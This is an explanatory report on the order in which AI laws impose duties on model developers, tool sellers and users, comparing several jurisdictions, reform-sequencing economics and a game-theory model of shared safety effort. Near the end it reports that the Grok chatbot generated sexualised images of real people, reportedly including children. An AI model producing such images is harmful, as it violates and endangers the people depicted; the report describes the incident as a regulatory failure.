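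South Korea's government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. The largest possible fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so the delay does little to reduce the regulator's leverage over big developers. A fine of that size would matter more to a start-up.

The act took effect on a single date, but in its first months it mainly affected firms between the users of AI products and the developers of the largest models. An organisation that only uses an AI product in its own work, such as a hospital or an employer, generally counts as a "user" under the act and has no duties, so the employer in the hiring example could be left out altogether. Safety duties for the largest models begin at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials acknowledged when the act took effect that no existing model met the full test.

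Many of those firms were not ready. Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed 101 AI companies shortly before the start, and only 2% had a compliance plan in place. Firms already knew that fines would come later, so the low figure may reflect a lack of urgency as much as difficulty with the rules. The survey also did not measure how the companies' AI systems behaved. Still, it suggests that starting all the obligations at once does not ensure that firms will comply with them right away.

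### China began with services

China has regulated AI through separate measures for different kinds of online service. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They require platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms able to sway public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023.

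In September 2025 China added detailed requirements for labelling AI-generated content, with a visible mark for users and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the marks. Amendments that added AI to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. By then, regulators had also published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities.

The order of China's rules follows from the concerns of the agency that led the drafting, the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose main job is to control online information. It was concerned about what the public would see, so it regulated the companies that show content to the public. The generative AI rules exempt research and any system that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a large model, and an employer can use one internally, without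 being subject to them.

The rules still applied to models indirectly. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is responsible for the legality of its training data, and must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Many Chinese chatbot companies train their own models, so a duty on the service often falls on the model developer too. When the developer is a separate firm, the service provider has to ask it for the information the authorities want. A duty on the provider can therefore put pressure on the developer before any law binds the developer directly.

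China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect before any of these measures, in November 2021. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and lets people object to important ones made by software alone. In the hiring example, this makes China more clearly downstream-first than it appears from its better-known AI rules.

Chinese regulators have already begun enforcement. The Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and mini-programs, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. That is a large number by the standards of any other AI regime. But it measures enforcement, and much of what the regulator targeted was content the government forbids, so it provides little evidence about whether fewer people were harmed.

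### Vietnam stages old systems by sector

Vietnam passed a general AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. New systems had to comply from that date. Systems already in operation then have until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 if they are in health care, education or finance.

Some of the sectors where an error can hurt people most therefore have the longest to comply, which is the reverse of ordering by severity of risk. Hospitals and banks may need more time because their systems are complex and other regulators already supervise them. Vietnam also limited the danger of waiting by letting its authorities order an older system to stop before its deadline if they find it could cause serious harm. The EU's legacy exemption for hiring tools would be less worrying if regulators had a similar power over them.

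### Comparing the timetables

The interim period in the table below is the time between the start of one group's main duties and the start of the other's, unless otherwise noted.

| Place | Order | Interim period | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Upstream-first | 28 months | Possible against model developers since August 2026 |
| Colorado | Hiring-tool firms and employers at once | None | Suspended by court order, with no fixed end |
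| California | Upstream-first | 12 months | Possible against frontier developers since January 2026 |
| New York | Downstream-first for employers in New York City | 42 months | Possible against city employers; state law not yet in force |
| South Korea | Developers and service companies at once | None | Fines suspended for at least a year |
| China | Services first | 42 months from the first algorithm rules to labelling | Active campaigns against services |
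| Vietnam | By sector, for existing systems | 6 months between sectors | Authorities can stop dangerous systems early |

Some of these contrasts are real differences in timing, most clearly in how the laws treat old products. The EU may exempt them indefinitely, Vietnam sets a deadline for them, and Colorado covers them from the first day. The gaps between when a law applies and when it is enforced are also real. The EU and South Korea chose a period without fines, while Colorado's gap came from a lawsuit.

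California regulated AI developers before employers who use AI, and New York did the reverse, but this difference has much more to do with what the laws cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, while the hiring rules address decisions about individuals. A California employer preparing for the hiring rules that start in January 2027 will find little in a frontier developer's safety framework about how a model ranks applicants, so having the framework a year early hardly helps. If California had swapped the two dates, applicants would have gained a year of protection and employers would have lost almost no useful information.

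In the EU, model developers' early duties include providing documentation to the firms that build on their models. This documentation can help the hiring-tool firm meet its own later duties. If the dates were swapped, the firm would have to comply before developers were required to provide it. In Colorado, the duties of the firm that sells the tool can similarly help the employer that uses it, but both firms' duties start on the same day. Colorado's rules appear to start all at once partly because they leave out most model developers.

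## What did economists learn about the order of reforms?

If one duty helps a firm meet another, as the EU's documentation rules may help a hiring-tool firm, starting them years apart has a drawback. Economists studied this problem on a far larger scale after 1989, when governments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union began to replace central planning with markets. Under planning, the state had owned most firms, set their prices and decided who received their output. Governments now had to free prices, sell firms, and build courts, tax offices and banks suited to a market economy, and they had to decide which of these to do first.

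Economists had no theory to guide them. Roland (2003), in *Transition*, recalls that they did not even predict the huge fall in output after governments freed prices. They still split into two camps. Advocates of a big bang, or shock therapy, wanted to carry out the main reforms quickly and together, while gradualists wanted to go step by step, with room to change course. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, write that the World Bank and especially the International Monetary Fund (IMF) favoured speed, and sometimes made it a condition of short-term support.

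### Why half a reform can be worse than none

The main argument for introducing the reforms all at once was that they were complementary, meaning that each was worth more with the others in place. *Transition*, a set of lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business, gives the example of free prices and better incentives for managers. If managers earn a share of profits while the state still fixes prices, they will make whatever the state has overpriced. Freeing prices without giving managers a share of profits leaves them little reason to respond to those prices.

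Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, showed how freeing part of an economy could damage the rest. They modelled a reform like the Soviet Union's after 1988, in which producers could sell to private firms at any price but had to sell to state firms at the state's price. Suppose a state furniture factory can turn a load of timber into goods worth 100, but may pay only 40 for the timber. A private workshop would make goods worth 60 from the same load, and offers 50. The sawmill sells to the workshop, and the economy loses 40. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

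The timber goes to the buyer who is free to bid, even though the other buyer would make better use of it. Murphy and colleagues use this diversion to explain several features of the Soviet reform, including the breakdown of coordination between producers, tighter policing of delivery quotas and bans on trading cooperatives.

They argue that their model also explains why partial reform worked in China. Under China's "dual-track" pricing, firms still had to deliver planned quantities at planned prices, and could charge market prices only for what they produced beyond the plan. State factories therefore kept their supplies while a market grew beside them. The damage in the Soviet case came from freeing one group of buyers without protecting the other group's inputs, which is a narrower problem than reforming step by step.

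Big-bang advocates also argued that partial reform creates political opposition to the next step, because some people get rich from it, such as traders who buy at the state price and resell at the market price. Roland thinks this argument is inconsistent with a strong claim that reforms are complementary, because if partial reform leaves a country much worse off, the country cannot stay there for long and has to go forward or back.

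### Starting before the results are known

Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland developed much of the theory behind gradualism. Their early paper *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (1991) models a government that wants to move workers out of unproductive industries but needs their approval. Workers differ in how easily they could find other jobs, and only they know how easily. Compensating everyone who has to leave may cost so much that the government prefers to start with a partial reform and go further in later rounds.

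Dewatripont and Roland's later model, in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995), adds doubt about whether the reforms will work at all. A government has two complementary reforms and does not know whether the full package will suit the country. If it knew, it would carry out a good package at once and reject a bad one, because stopping halfway does harm. Without that knowledge, it can introduce one reform, look at the result, and then either add the second or reverse the first.

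The lecture slides break the difference between the two strategies into three parts. Gradualism causes interim suffering, because one reform works badly without the other, and it delays the benefits of the full package. But it also gives the government the option to reverse early, which is valuable if the first results are bad. Gradualism is better when the value of that option outweighs the suffering and delay combined.

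This argument for gradualism holds only when undoing the whole package is expensive and undoing one step is cheaper. As Merlevede and Schoors explain, if a government could undo the whole package for free, a big bang would be the better experiment because it would show the full result sooner.

The choice between a big bang and gradualism also depends on what people are unsure about. If everyone knows that a reform will benefit the country but nobody knows who will lose, then according to the slides, a big bang always does at least as well as gradualism, because people would learn nothing from the first step about whether the package works.

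The 1995 model also implies that governments should start with the reforms that will create support for the next ones. If voters can keep a popular reform that has gone well only by accepting a second, less popular one, more of them will accept it. Roland sees this pattern in China, where the government broke up collective farms first and moved on to the harder job of restructuring state industry after farm reform had brought large gains.

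Governments can also use sequencing to divide opponents. The 1991 paper shows that a government that controls the agenda can win majority approval for plans that leave most people worse off over time. The government does this by threatening to form a different majority for the next vote.

### An example with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that two reforms together are equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 8. A government that carries out both irreversibly can expect a gain of ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1.

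If the government instead starts with one reform, it loses *c* during the interim period, from both the suffering and the delay, and then learns how the full package would turn out. It adds the second reform and gains 10 if the package would turn out well, and otherwise stops with no further loss. Its expected gain is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − *c*, or 5 − *c*. Gradualism is better only if *c* is below 4, which is the value of avoiding an even chance of losing 8. When the reforms are strongly complementary, *c* is high because each does badly alone.

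The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Both at once | One first | One first is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1 | 5 − *c* | *c* is below 4 |
| The news is right only 80% of the time | 1 | 3.2 − *c* | *c* is below 2.2 |
| Stopping after the first reform costs 4 | 1 | 3 − *c* | *c* is below 2 |
| The first reform reveals nothing | 1 | 1 − *c* | Never |
| The government can undo a failed package for free | 5 | 5 − *c* | Never |

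When the news is 80% accurate, the government sometimes abandons a good package and sometimes completes a bad one, so the highest interim cost it should accept falls by almost half.

### What happened to growth

Merlevede and Schoors estimated how reform, growth and foreign investment affected each other in 25 former planned economies, using 253 observations. They measured reform with a European Bank for Reconstruction and Development index that runs from 1 for a planned economy to 4.3 for a market economy. New reforms lowered growth at first, although the estimate is imprecise. Reforms already in place raised growth, and reversing reforms lowered it.

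They then simulated an average country on two paths. The fast path reaches full reform in the fourth year and the slow one in the ninth. If nothing goes wrong, the fast reformer's economy shrinks by 17.9% in the first year, compared with 13.7% for the slow reformer. By the fourth year the fast reformer's economy is growing again while the slow reformer's is still shrinking, and a year later the fast reformer has the higher output. But if the government reverses course in the third year, the fast reformer does not catch up with the slow one within nine years.

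The choice therefore depends on how likely a reversal is. A government that cares only about output at the end of the transition should prefer gradualism if it thinks the chance of reversal is at or above a threshold of 41% to 52%, depending on the year it expects the reversal. If it cares about total output over the transition, the threshold falls to between 26% and 31%, and discounting future output lowers it slightly further. Twelve of the 25 countries had at least one reversal.

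These results partly follow from how the simulation treats a reversal: both countries fall back to the same level of reform, so the fast one falls further. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that speed makes a reversal less likely, which was one of the main reasons people wanted a big bang. If a slow reformer faced a 40% chance of reversal and a fast one only 15%, the thresholds alone would no longer be enough to decide which speed was better. Another problem is that the index relies on subjective ratings by people who had often already seen how the economy was doing.

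Other economists' findings favoured speed. Fischer and Sahay, both at the IMF, reviewed the first decade of transition and concluded that faster reform brought quicker recovery and higher growth. Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. They found that most countries that moved ahead early were still ahead 25 years later. But they also note that leaders committed to freeing markets tended to be committed to building institutions afterwards. That commitment might explain both the speed and the growth.

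Reviews of the wider literature show that estimates of how reform affects growth depend heavily on method. *Does Reform Work?* (Babetskii and Campos, 2007) collected estimates from 43 studies. A third were positive and significant, a third negative and significant, and the rest not significant. A later review of 60 studies, Babecký and Havránek's *Structural Reforms and Economic Growth*, was more favourable, finding substantial costs in the short run but strong gains in the long run. The Cato Institute's *Do Market Reforms Cause Growth?* puts the turning point from costs to gains at about three to five years after a reform.

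Most of this evidence is about how much or how fast countries reformed, rather than which reform came first. Merlevede and Schoors use an index that averages eight ratings, so two countries could have the same score after reforming in opposite orders. *Exploring policy complementarities in transition economies* comes closer to the question by measuring how well reforms in nine policy areas complemented each other in 30 countries from 1989 to 2012. Growth was higher where complementarity improved. This supports the idea behind the big bang, but a capable government might both coordinate its reforms better and get more growth for other reasons.

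### China and Eastern Europe

China reformed gradually and grew for decades, while Russia tried shock therapy and its economy shrank through most of the 1990s. Many people took this as proof that gradualism works better. Sachs and Woo, in *Understanding China's Economic Performance*, describe two schools that explain China's growth differently. The experimentalist school credits the step-by-step method and the unusual institutions it produced, such as enterprises owned by townships and villages. The convergence school thinks China grew because its economy was becoming more like other market economies, and that gradualism contributed little.

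Sachs, Woo and colleagues (1994), in *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe*, point out that China was a peasant farming society, while Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union were urban and had too much industry. New Chinese firms could hire people from the farms, so the state factories did not have to shrink. In Poland or Russia, new industries had to draw their workers largely from old ones, so the old factories did have to shrink.

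The best speed of reform may depend on a country's starting conditions. In *Complementarities in economic reform*, Friedman and Johnson (1996) modelled reforms that complement each other but have adjustment costs that rise steeply with the amount of change made at once. In their model, a country should reform faster if it starts in a deeper crisis, has stronger institutions in favour of reform, and has more potential entrepreneurs. They concluded that radical reform suited most of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, while gradualism suited China better. If they are right, China's timetable would have been a mistake in Poland even though it worked in China.

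Comparing Poland with Russia does not solve the problem, because Poland could expect to join the European Union and Russia could not. Roland argues that this prospect made people in Central Europe more willing to accept the hardships of reform and gave them more to lose by reversing it.

The labels are also less clear than they sound. Poland, the classic example of a big bang, freed its prices in January 1990 but reformed taxes and banking only in 1993, and its mass privatisation was years late. Russia freed prices in January 1992 and sold off much of its industry by the end of 1994, but did not bring inflation under control until 1995.

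Economists disagree about whether rapid or gradual reform produced Russia's oligarchs, the few businessmen who gained control of its largest firms. Roland blames rapid privatisation, which the government designed to be irreversible and which created owners powerful enough to block tax reform and stronger law enforcement. Havrylyshyn and colleagues blame gradualism, which they think let elites enrich themselves while reforms were incomplete.

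In their survey *Great expectations*, Girardi, Veneziani and Wengle (2023) call the debate over speed rather inconclusive and doubt that speed was the main reason for success. Their list of clear successes includes Poland and the Czech Republic as well as China and Vietnam. They put more weight on expectations. A manager who thinks other firms will ignore the new rules has more reason to ignore them too, so a reform may fail because people expect it to. They acknowledge that no study has comparable data on what people expected when reforms began.

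### What carries over to AI duties

AI duties can also have an interim cost, although it is usually milder. In the hiring example, it is the harm to applicants while only some of the duties apply, plus any work firms do on documents that no one can use yet. Half an economic reform could leave a country worse off than no reform, whereas half a set of AI duties will more often give applicants less protection than the full set would, but no less than they had before. A partial set could still be worse than none if a duty on the model developer made the employer less careful.

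This interim loss is larger when the duties complement each other, so it is larger for the EU's model and hiring duties, which build on each other, than for California's frontier and hiring rules, which do not. But because California's rules are unconnected, the state can learn little about regulating hiring from its frontier rules, and a small interim loss does not strengthen the case for staging if there is nothing to learn.

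To learn from one reform, legislators also need to see its results before they decide on the next. EU legislators postponed the hiring duties before they had seen any enforcement of the model duties. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before enforcing it, so legislators there learned about the objections to the law but not about its effects.

Early results may also be misleading. In the transition economies, even successful reforms began with a recession, so a government that judged them after a year would have abandoned many good ones. AI obligations probably follow a similar pattern on a smaller scale, because firms pay for compliance at the start and any reduction in discrimination takes longer to appear.

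The case for phasing in AI obligations is partly weakened if they are easy to reverse. When reforms are easy to reverse, economists recommend trying them all at once and dropping those that fail. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty much more easily than it can take back a factory it has sold, although firms would lose what they had spent on compliance.

But waiting can be hard to undo. In the economists' models, a government that stops after a bad first step ends up roughly where it began. Under the EU's legacy exemption, however, hiring tools introduced during a delay can remain in use and exempt long after the delay ends. In the worked example, gradualism is the better choice if the interim cost is 2. If the delay also lets in exempt tools that do lasting harm worth 3, the cost rises to 5 and gradualism becomes the worse choice.

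AI safety has no measure equivalent to economic growth. Countries publish output figures every year, and these eventually reflect both the costs and the benefits of reform. The cost of an AI duty falls mainly on firms, while the benefit goes mainly to people such as job applicants and is much harder to measure. Nobody has estimates that could replace the +10 and −8 in the example. A legislature therefore cannot use the reversal thresholds from the transition economies to decide how long to wait between duties.

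AI also changes faster than the reforms' goal did. The simulated reforms took between four and nine years, and the aim of building a market economy was much the same at the end as at the beginning. AI developers replace their models far more often. A test that a developer learns to run well in 2025 may be a poor guide to the models inside hiring tools in December 2027. If a stage lasts longer than its lessons stay useful, a legislature accepts the drawbacks of a partial law in the meantime and gains little from the delay. Lessons about institutions, such as how to handle complaints or share documents between firms, should last longer than lessons about a particular model.

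This theory suggests starting with duties that are useful alone or that later duties depend on, whether they fall upstream or downstream. In hiring, an employer needs no help from the model developer to tell applicants that it uses software, while the software firm needs the developer's documentation for almost everything it does later. A timetable based on this reasoning would start both of those duties early, at opposite ends of the supply chain, and leave detailed bias testing until the documents had arrived.

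## Can a duty on one firm reduce another firm's safety effort?

A legal duty on one firm can change how other firms in its supply chain behave. If the law required companies that sell hiring tools to make them safe, for example, the developer of the underlying model might leave more of the safety work to them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, to prove that a weak duty on only the downstream firm (here, the tool seller) can leave a product less safe than no duty. This result is theoretical, and does not measure what AI companies do.

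### A developer and a specialist

The model has two firms. A general-purpose developer first chooses how safe to make its AI model. A specialist, such as the software firm in the hiring example, then adapts that AI model for a particular use. The specialist can add safety but cannot remove any. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

Before either firm starts, a regulator may announce a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both. If either firm would lose money under the rules, it stays out, so no product is made and both firms earn nothing.

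Write β₀ for the safety of the developer's model and β₁ for the safety of the finished product. The firms earn:

- Developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- Specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of it, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each firm. Costs rise with the square of a firm's contribution, so each further unit of safety costs more than the last. A rule backfires if it lowers β₁.

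The table sets *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and splits revenue equally. The units are arbitrary. Laufer and colleagues worked out the cases with no rule and with two minimums, and the other rows come from applying their formulas to the same two firms.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
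| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

With no rule, each firm stops at a safety effort of 0.25. It keeps half of any extra revenue, and more safety work would cost it more than that half. Each firm then earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

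### Why the developer does less

A minimum of 0.49 for the specialist can remove the developer's incentive to do safety work, even though the product already reached 0.50 without it. The developer knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 to sell anything, however unsafe the underlying model is. If the developer does no safety work, it has no costs and still collects half the revenue, 0.245. The specialist then has to supply all 0.49 itself, which costs it almost everything it earns. It still goes ahead because it makes a profit of 0.005, and it would make nothing if it didn't sell.

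The developer has cut its contribution by 0.25 and the specialist has raised its own by only 0.24, so the product is slightly less safe. Without the rule, the developer could not have gained by cutting its contribution, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the lower revenue would have hurt both firms.

In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the specialist backfires. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. Just above 0.375, the developer withdraws and the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. The weakest rule that changes the developer's behaviour therefore does the most damage. A minimum above 0.5 cannot backfire, because the specialist must meet it, but the developer may still do less. At a minimum of 0.6, the developer contributes only about 0.05.

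The range of harmful rules is narrower when the developer receives a smaller share of the revenue. With a 20% share, it runs only from 0.45 to 0.5.

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the situation to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks because they know the restaurants will do a final inspection.

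### Why two minimums can help both firms

Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but keeps only half the revenue that work brings in, so both do less than would be best for them jointly. If each contributed 0.5, the product would reach 1.0 and each firm would earn 0.25, compared with 0.1875 with no rule.

The two firms cannot secure the extra effort by promising it. Once the developer has contributed its 0.5, the specialist can earn 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25, or 0.25 by keeping its promise. Breaking the promise earns it more but leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it never makes the extra effort.

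Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist solve this problem, because each firm can rely on the other to meet its minimum. Laufer and colleagues call this a commitment device and suggest it may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Setting a minimum of 1 for the specialist alone produces an equally safe product, but the developer captures the gains. The developer contributes 0.29, just enough to stop the specialist from leaving, and earns more than under any other rule in the table.

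### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues proved two theorems for firms with costs of this form, provided both firms get some of the revenue. The first is that there is always a minimum for the specialist that backfires, and it lies below the safety level the firms would reach without regulation. The second is that there is always a pair of minimums that makes both firms better off. This pair requires the developer to do slightly more than it would without regulation (an extra ε) and the finished product to be safer by twice that amount (2ε).

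The journal version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), lets firms invest in performance as well as safety. Work on one may make the other more expensive. A cross-term in each firm's costs, *c*<sub>αβ</sub>, measures this, with α standing for performance and β for safety. Backfiring rules exist if, for both firms, the cross-term is smaller than all three of these quantities:

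- √(*c*<sub>αα</sub>*c*<sub>ββ</sub>)
- *c*<sub>αα</sub>*r*<sub>β</sub> / *r*<sub>α</sub>
- *c*<sub>ββ</sub>*r*<sub>α</sub> / *r*<sub>β</sub>

In words, safety and performance work must not interfere with each other so much that a firm would rather do only one. The theorem on mutual benefit is stricter and requires the absolute value of the cross-term to be below the same limits. This also excludes cases where doing both together saves a lot of money, because such firms may already invest enough for their own purposes.

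(As printed, the journal's backfiring theorem sets the specialist's minimum just below the developer's own unregulated level. In the example that would be just under 0.25, which changes nothing. The argument works for a minimum just below the final level, 0.50.)

These theorems show that harmful rules exist, but not that legislators are likely to choose one. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms could bargain over how to split the revenue. Some rules still backfired, but only in a narrow range and with modest effects on safety. Rules that benefited both firms were more common. The paper's real-world comparisons come from outside AI and include internet companies in the 1990s that had a legal reason not to moderate users' posts.

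### The same cases as stages of a law

In Laufer and colleagues' model, firms choose once, under rules they know in advance, so it does not cover staged laws. Reading the cases as successive stages goes beyond the paper and assumes that the firms build a new product in each stage and that neither looks ahead. The table applies this reading to two laws. Both end with a minimum of 0.5 for the developer, but one has a strict minimum for the specialist and the other a weak one.

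| Specialist's minimum | Order | Safety in the interim period | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (1) | Upstream-first | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Strict (1) | Downstream-first | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak (0.49) | Upstream-first | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weak (0.49) | Downstream-first | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Under an all-at-once law, safety stays at 0.50 until the law starts and then goes straight to the final level.

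Neither order is always safer. Starting with the downstream duty brings the full benefit immediately if that duty is strict, but if it is weak, the interim is worse than having no law. Upstream-first gives 0.75 either way, so it is the more cautious choice when a legislature does not know whether its downstream duty requires more than firms already do, as is usually the case with AI.

The strict downstream-first case is also fragile, because the specialist earns nothing. If the developer underestimated the specialist's other costs even slightly, the specialist would leave and there would be no product.

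Upstream-first cannot backfire in this model because the specialist adds 0.25 however much the developer has done. The specialist's addition is constant because customers are assumed to pay the same for every unit of safety. If they valued extra safety less in a product that was already fairly safe, the specialist would do less when the developer did more, and final safety would rise by less than the developer's increase. An upstream duty could make a product less safe only through something outside the model, such as an employer taking the developer's documents as proof that a hiring tool is fair.

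The model's rules also require a measurable level of safety, which most AI duties now in force do not. New York City's audit law, for example, sets no minimum score. In the formulas, the EU's documentation duty for model developers would mainly lower *c*₁, since the documents make the specialist's work cheaper. If they halved *c*₁, the specialist would add 0.5 instead of 0.25, and final safety would rise to 0.75 without any required minimum. This is a small case of complementary reforms, and it favours starting upstream for a different reason from the one in the table.

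### If firms expect the second stage

A developer may not withdraw if it knows that its own duty is coming. Suppose the specialist's minimum of 0.49 applies now and the developer's minimum of 0.5 applies later to the same AI model. Assume that earlier safety work carries over and that the developer's later revenue is the same either way. Doing nothing in the first stage earns the developer an extra 0.0575. But raising the model from 0 to 0.5 later costs 0.25, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 costs only 0.0625. Doing nothing would therefore add 0.1875 to the developer's later costs, far more than it gains, so it should keep working.

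That calculation changes if the developer plans to replace the model before the second stage, because the developer could then reduce its safety effort without facing the later cost. The expectation of a later duty therefore probably restrains AI developers only when the gap between stages is short and the date is credible. A legacy exemption would weaken the restraint further, because the less safe product could stay in use after the developer's duty began.

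Expectations also matter under upstream-first. If the specialist's later duty is strict, the developer earns 0.125 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second, so it wants the second stage to begin. The specialist's earnings fall from 0.3125 to 0.25, which gives it a reason to ask for a delay. Under downstream-first with the same duties, the developer gains from a delay and the specialist loses.

### If safety is more than one number

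Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply. In practice, a specialist that makes a hiring tool can test its scores for bias but cannot change the developer's training data. The effect of a downstream duty therefore depends on whether it covers problems that only the developer can fix. If it does, the specialist cannot comply alone, and a developer that withdrew its safety effort would lose the sale. Otherwise, the specialist could pass every required test while the developer neglected problems the tests do not cover, and the loss of safety could be larger than in the example.

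The assumption that specialists never make a model less safe is also doubtful. In a 2025 version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that fine-tuning a model to improve its performance can damage its safeguards. If so, a minimum for the developer's model would guarantee less about the finished product, and the 0.75 for upstream-first in the interim period would be too optimistic.

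### If there are more firms

Suppose the developer in the example sold the same model to specialists in ten equal markets, and only hiring had a minimum. The formulas imply that the developer would cut its safety work by at most a tenth, because it would still want the revenue that safety brings in the other nine. So a weak hiring rule would probably have little effect on how a large developer trains its models. But any cut would affect customers in all ten markets, including the nine with no new rule.

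Competition between developers could also limit the problem. In the 0.49 case, the specialist earns 0.005 with a developer that does nothing. It would earn 0.1875 with a rival that contributes 0.25 and takes the same share of revenue, so it has a strong reason to switch. Laufer and colleagues think competition could plausibly reduce backfiring for this reason, but they did not model it. Competition may also reduce safety when companies race to build more powerful systems, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*.

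The main challenge to the backfiring result is *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one developer selling to several competing firms. In the model, a minimum safety requirement on either the developer or the firms raises investment in safety, although strict requirements reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks.

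Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier paper's simplified costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The second reason needs some qualification, because Laufer and colleagues did let firms bargain in some simulations. Their firms agree on shares before doing any safety work, so a developer keeps its share even if it then does less. Tsoy's developer instead negotiates its fees after investing, when customers can see what they are buying. The timing of the contract may therefore matter more than whether firms bargain.

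Rules that are not about safety can have similar side effects. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) studied product quality in a market with one model provider and two competing downstream firms. They found that policies that increase price competition can give the downstream firms less reason to invest in fine-tuning, and that these policies benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive.

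### If the specialist may not comply

The developer gains by withdrawing only if the specialist meets its minimum. If the developer does nothing and the specialist ignores the rule, adding its usual 0.25, final safety is 0.25, half of what it would be with no rule. The specialist then earns 0.0625, compared with 0.005 by complying, so it will break the rule unless it expects a penalty larger than the difference.

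The developer also loses in this case, earning 0.125 instead of 0.1875, so it should withdraw only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above about 52%. A downstream duty that everyone expects firms to ignore does little good, but it also gives the developer no reason to do less. New York City's audit law may be an example, since few employers had posted the reports it requires. The outcome is worst when the developer does less because it expects the specialist to comply, and the specialist doesn't.

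*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a related game in which a developer chooses whether to comply with rules on how openly it releases its model. The developer weighs the strength of the regulation against its model's performance when deciding how open to be. In one simulation with a weak starting model, some rules made both the developer and the specialist firm better off. With a stronger starting model, a higher openness requirement led the specialist to invest and earn more, at the developer's expense.

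## What gaps open when model developers are regulated first?

In Laufer and colleagues' model, regulating the developer first cannot make a product less safe. But it can leave harms that no firm yet has a duty to prevent. Some harm arises only when an organisation uses a system, and a later firm can add harm by modifying the AI model. Harm can also go unnoticed because it falls between two authorities' remits or because nobody has to report it.

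These gaps can come from the order of the duties, the law's scope or weak enforcement. Order is the cause if another stage of the same law covers the harm but has not yet taken effect. If no stage covers the harm, the cause is the law's scope, and swapping the dates would not close the gap. If a duty already applies but no authority acts on it, the cause is weak enforcement.

### Hiring tools in use

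In hiring, the order in which obligations take effect causes most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks's experiment showed that a model can pass a simple bias test and still favour some groups when an employer uses it. The AI Act does not require the tool's seller or the employer to check for this until December 2027. If the EU had started with the hiring duties, both would already have to check, though with less documentation from the developer.

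Some of the gap will remain after 2027 because of the law's scope. From December 2027, certain deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted a template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance. A retailer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applicants will not have to make the assessment.

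### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. The paper also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. X blocked Grok from undressing real people after an international outcry.

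The table shows how the main EU rules stood in January 2026. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms.

| EU rule | In force | Enforceable | Covered the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for developers of the most capable models | Yes, but models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 | No | Uncertain |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | No | No | No, because general image tools are not on the list |
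| AI Act duty to mark AI-made images | No | No | Only by labelling them as artificial |
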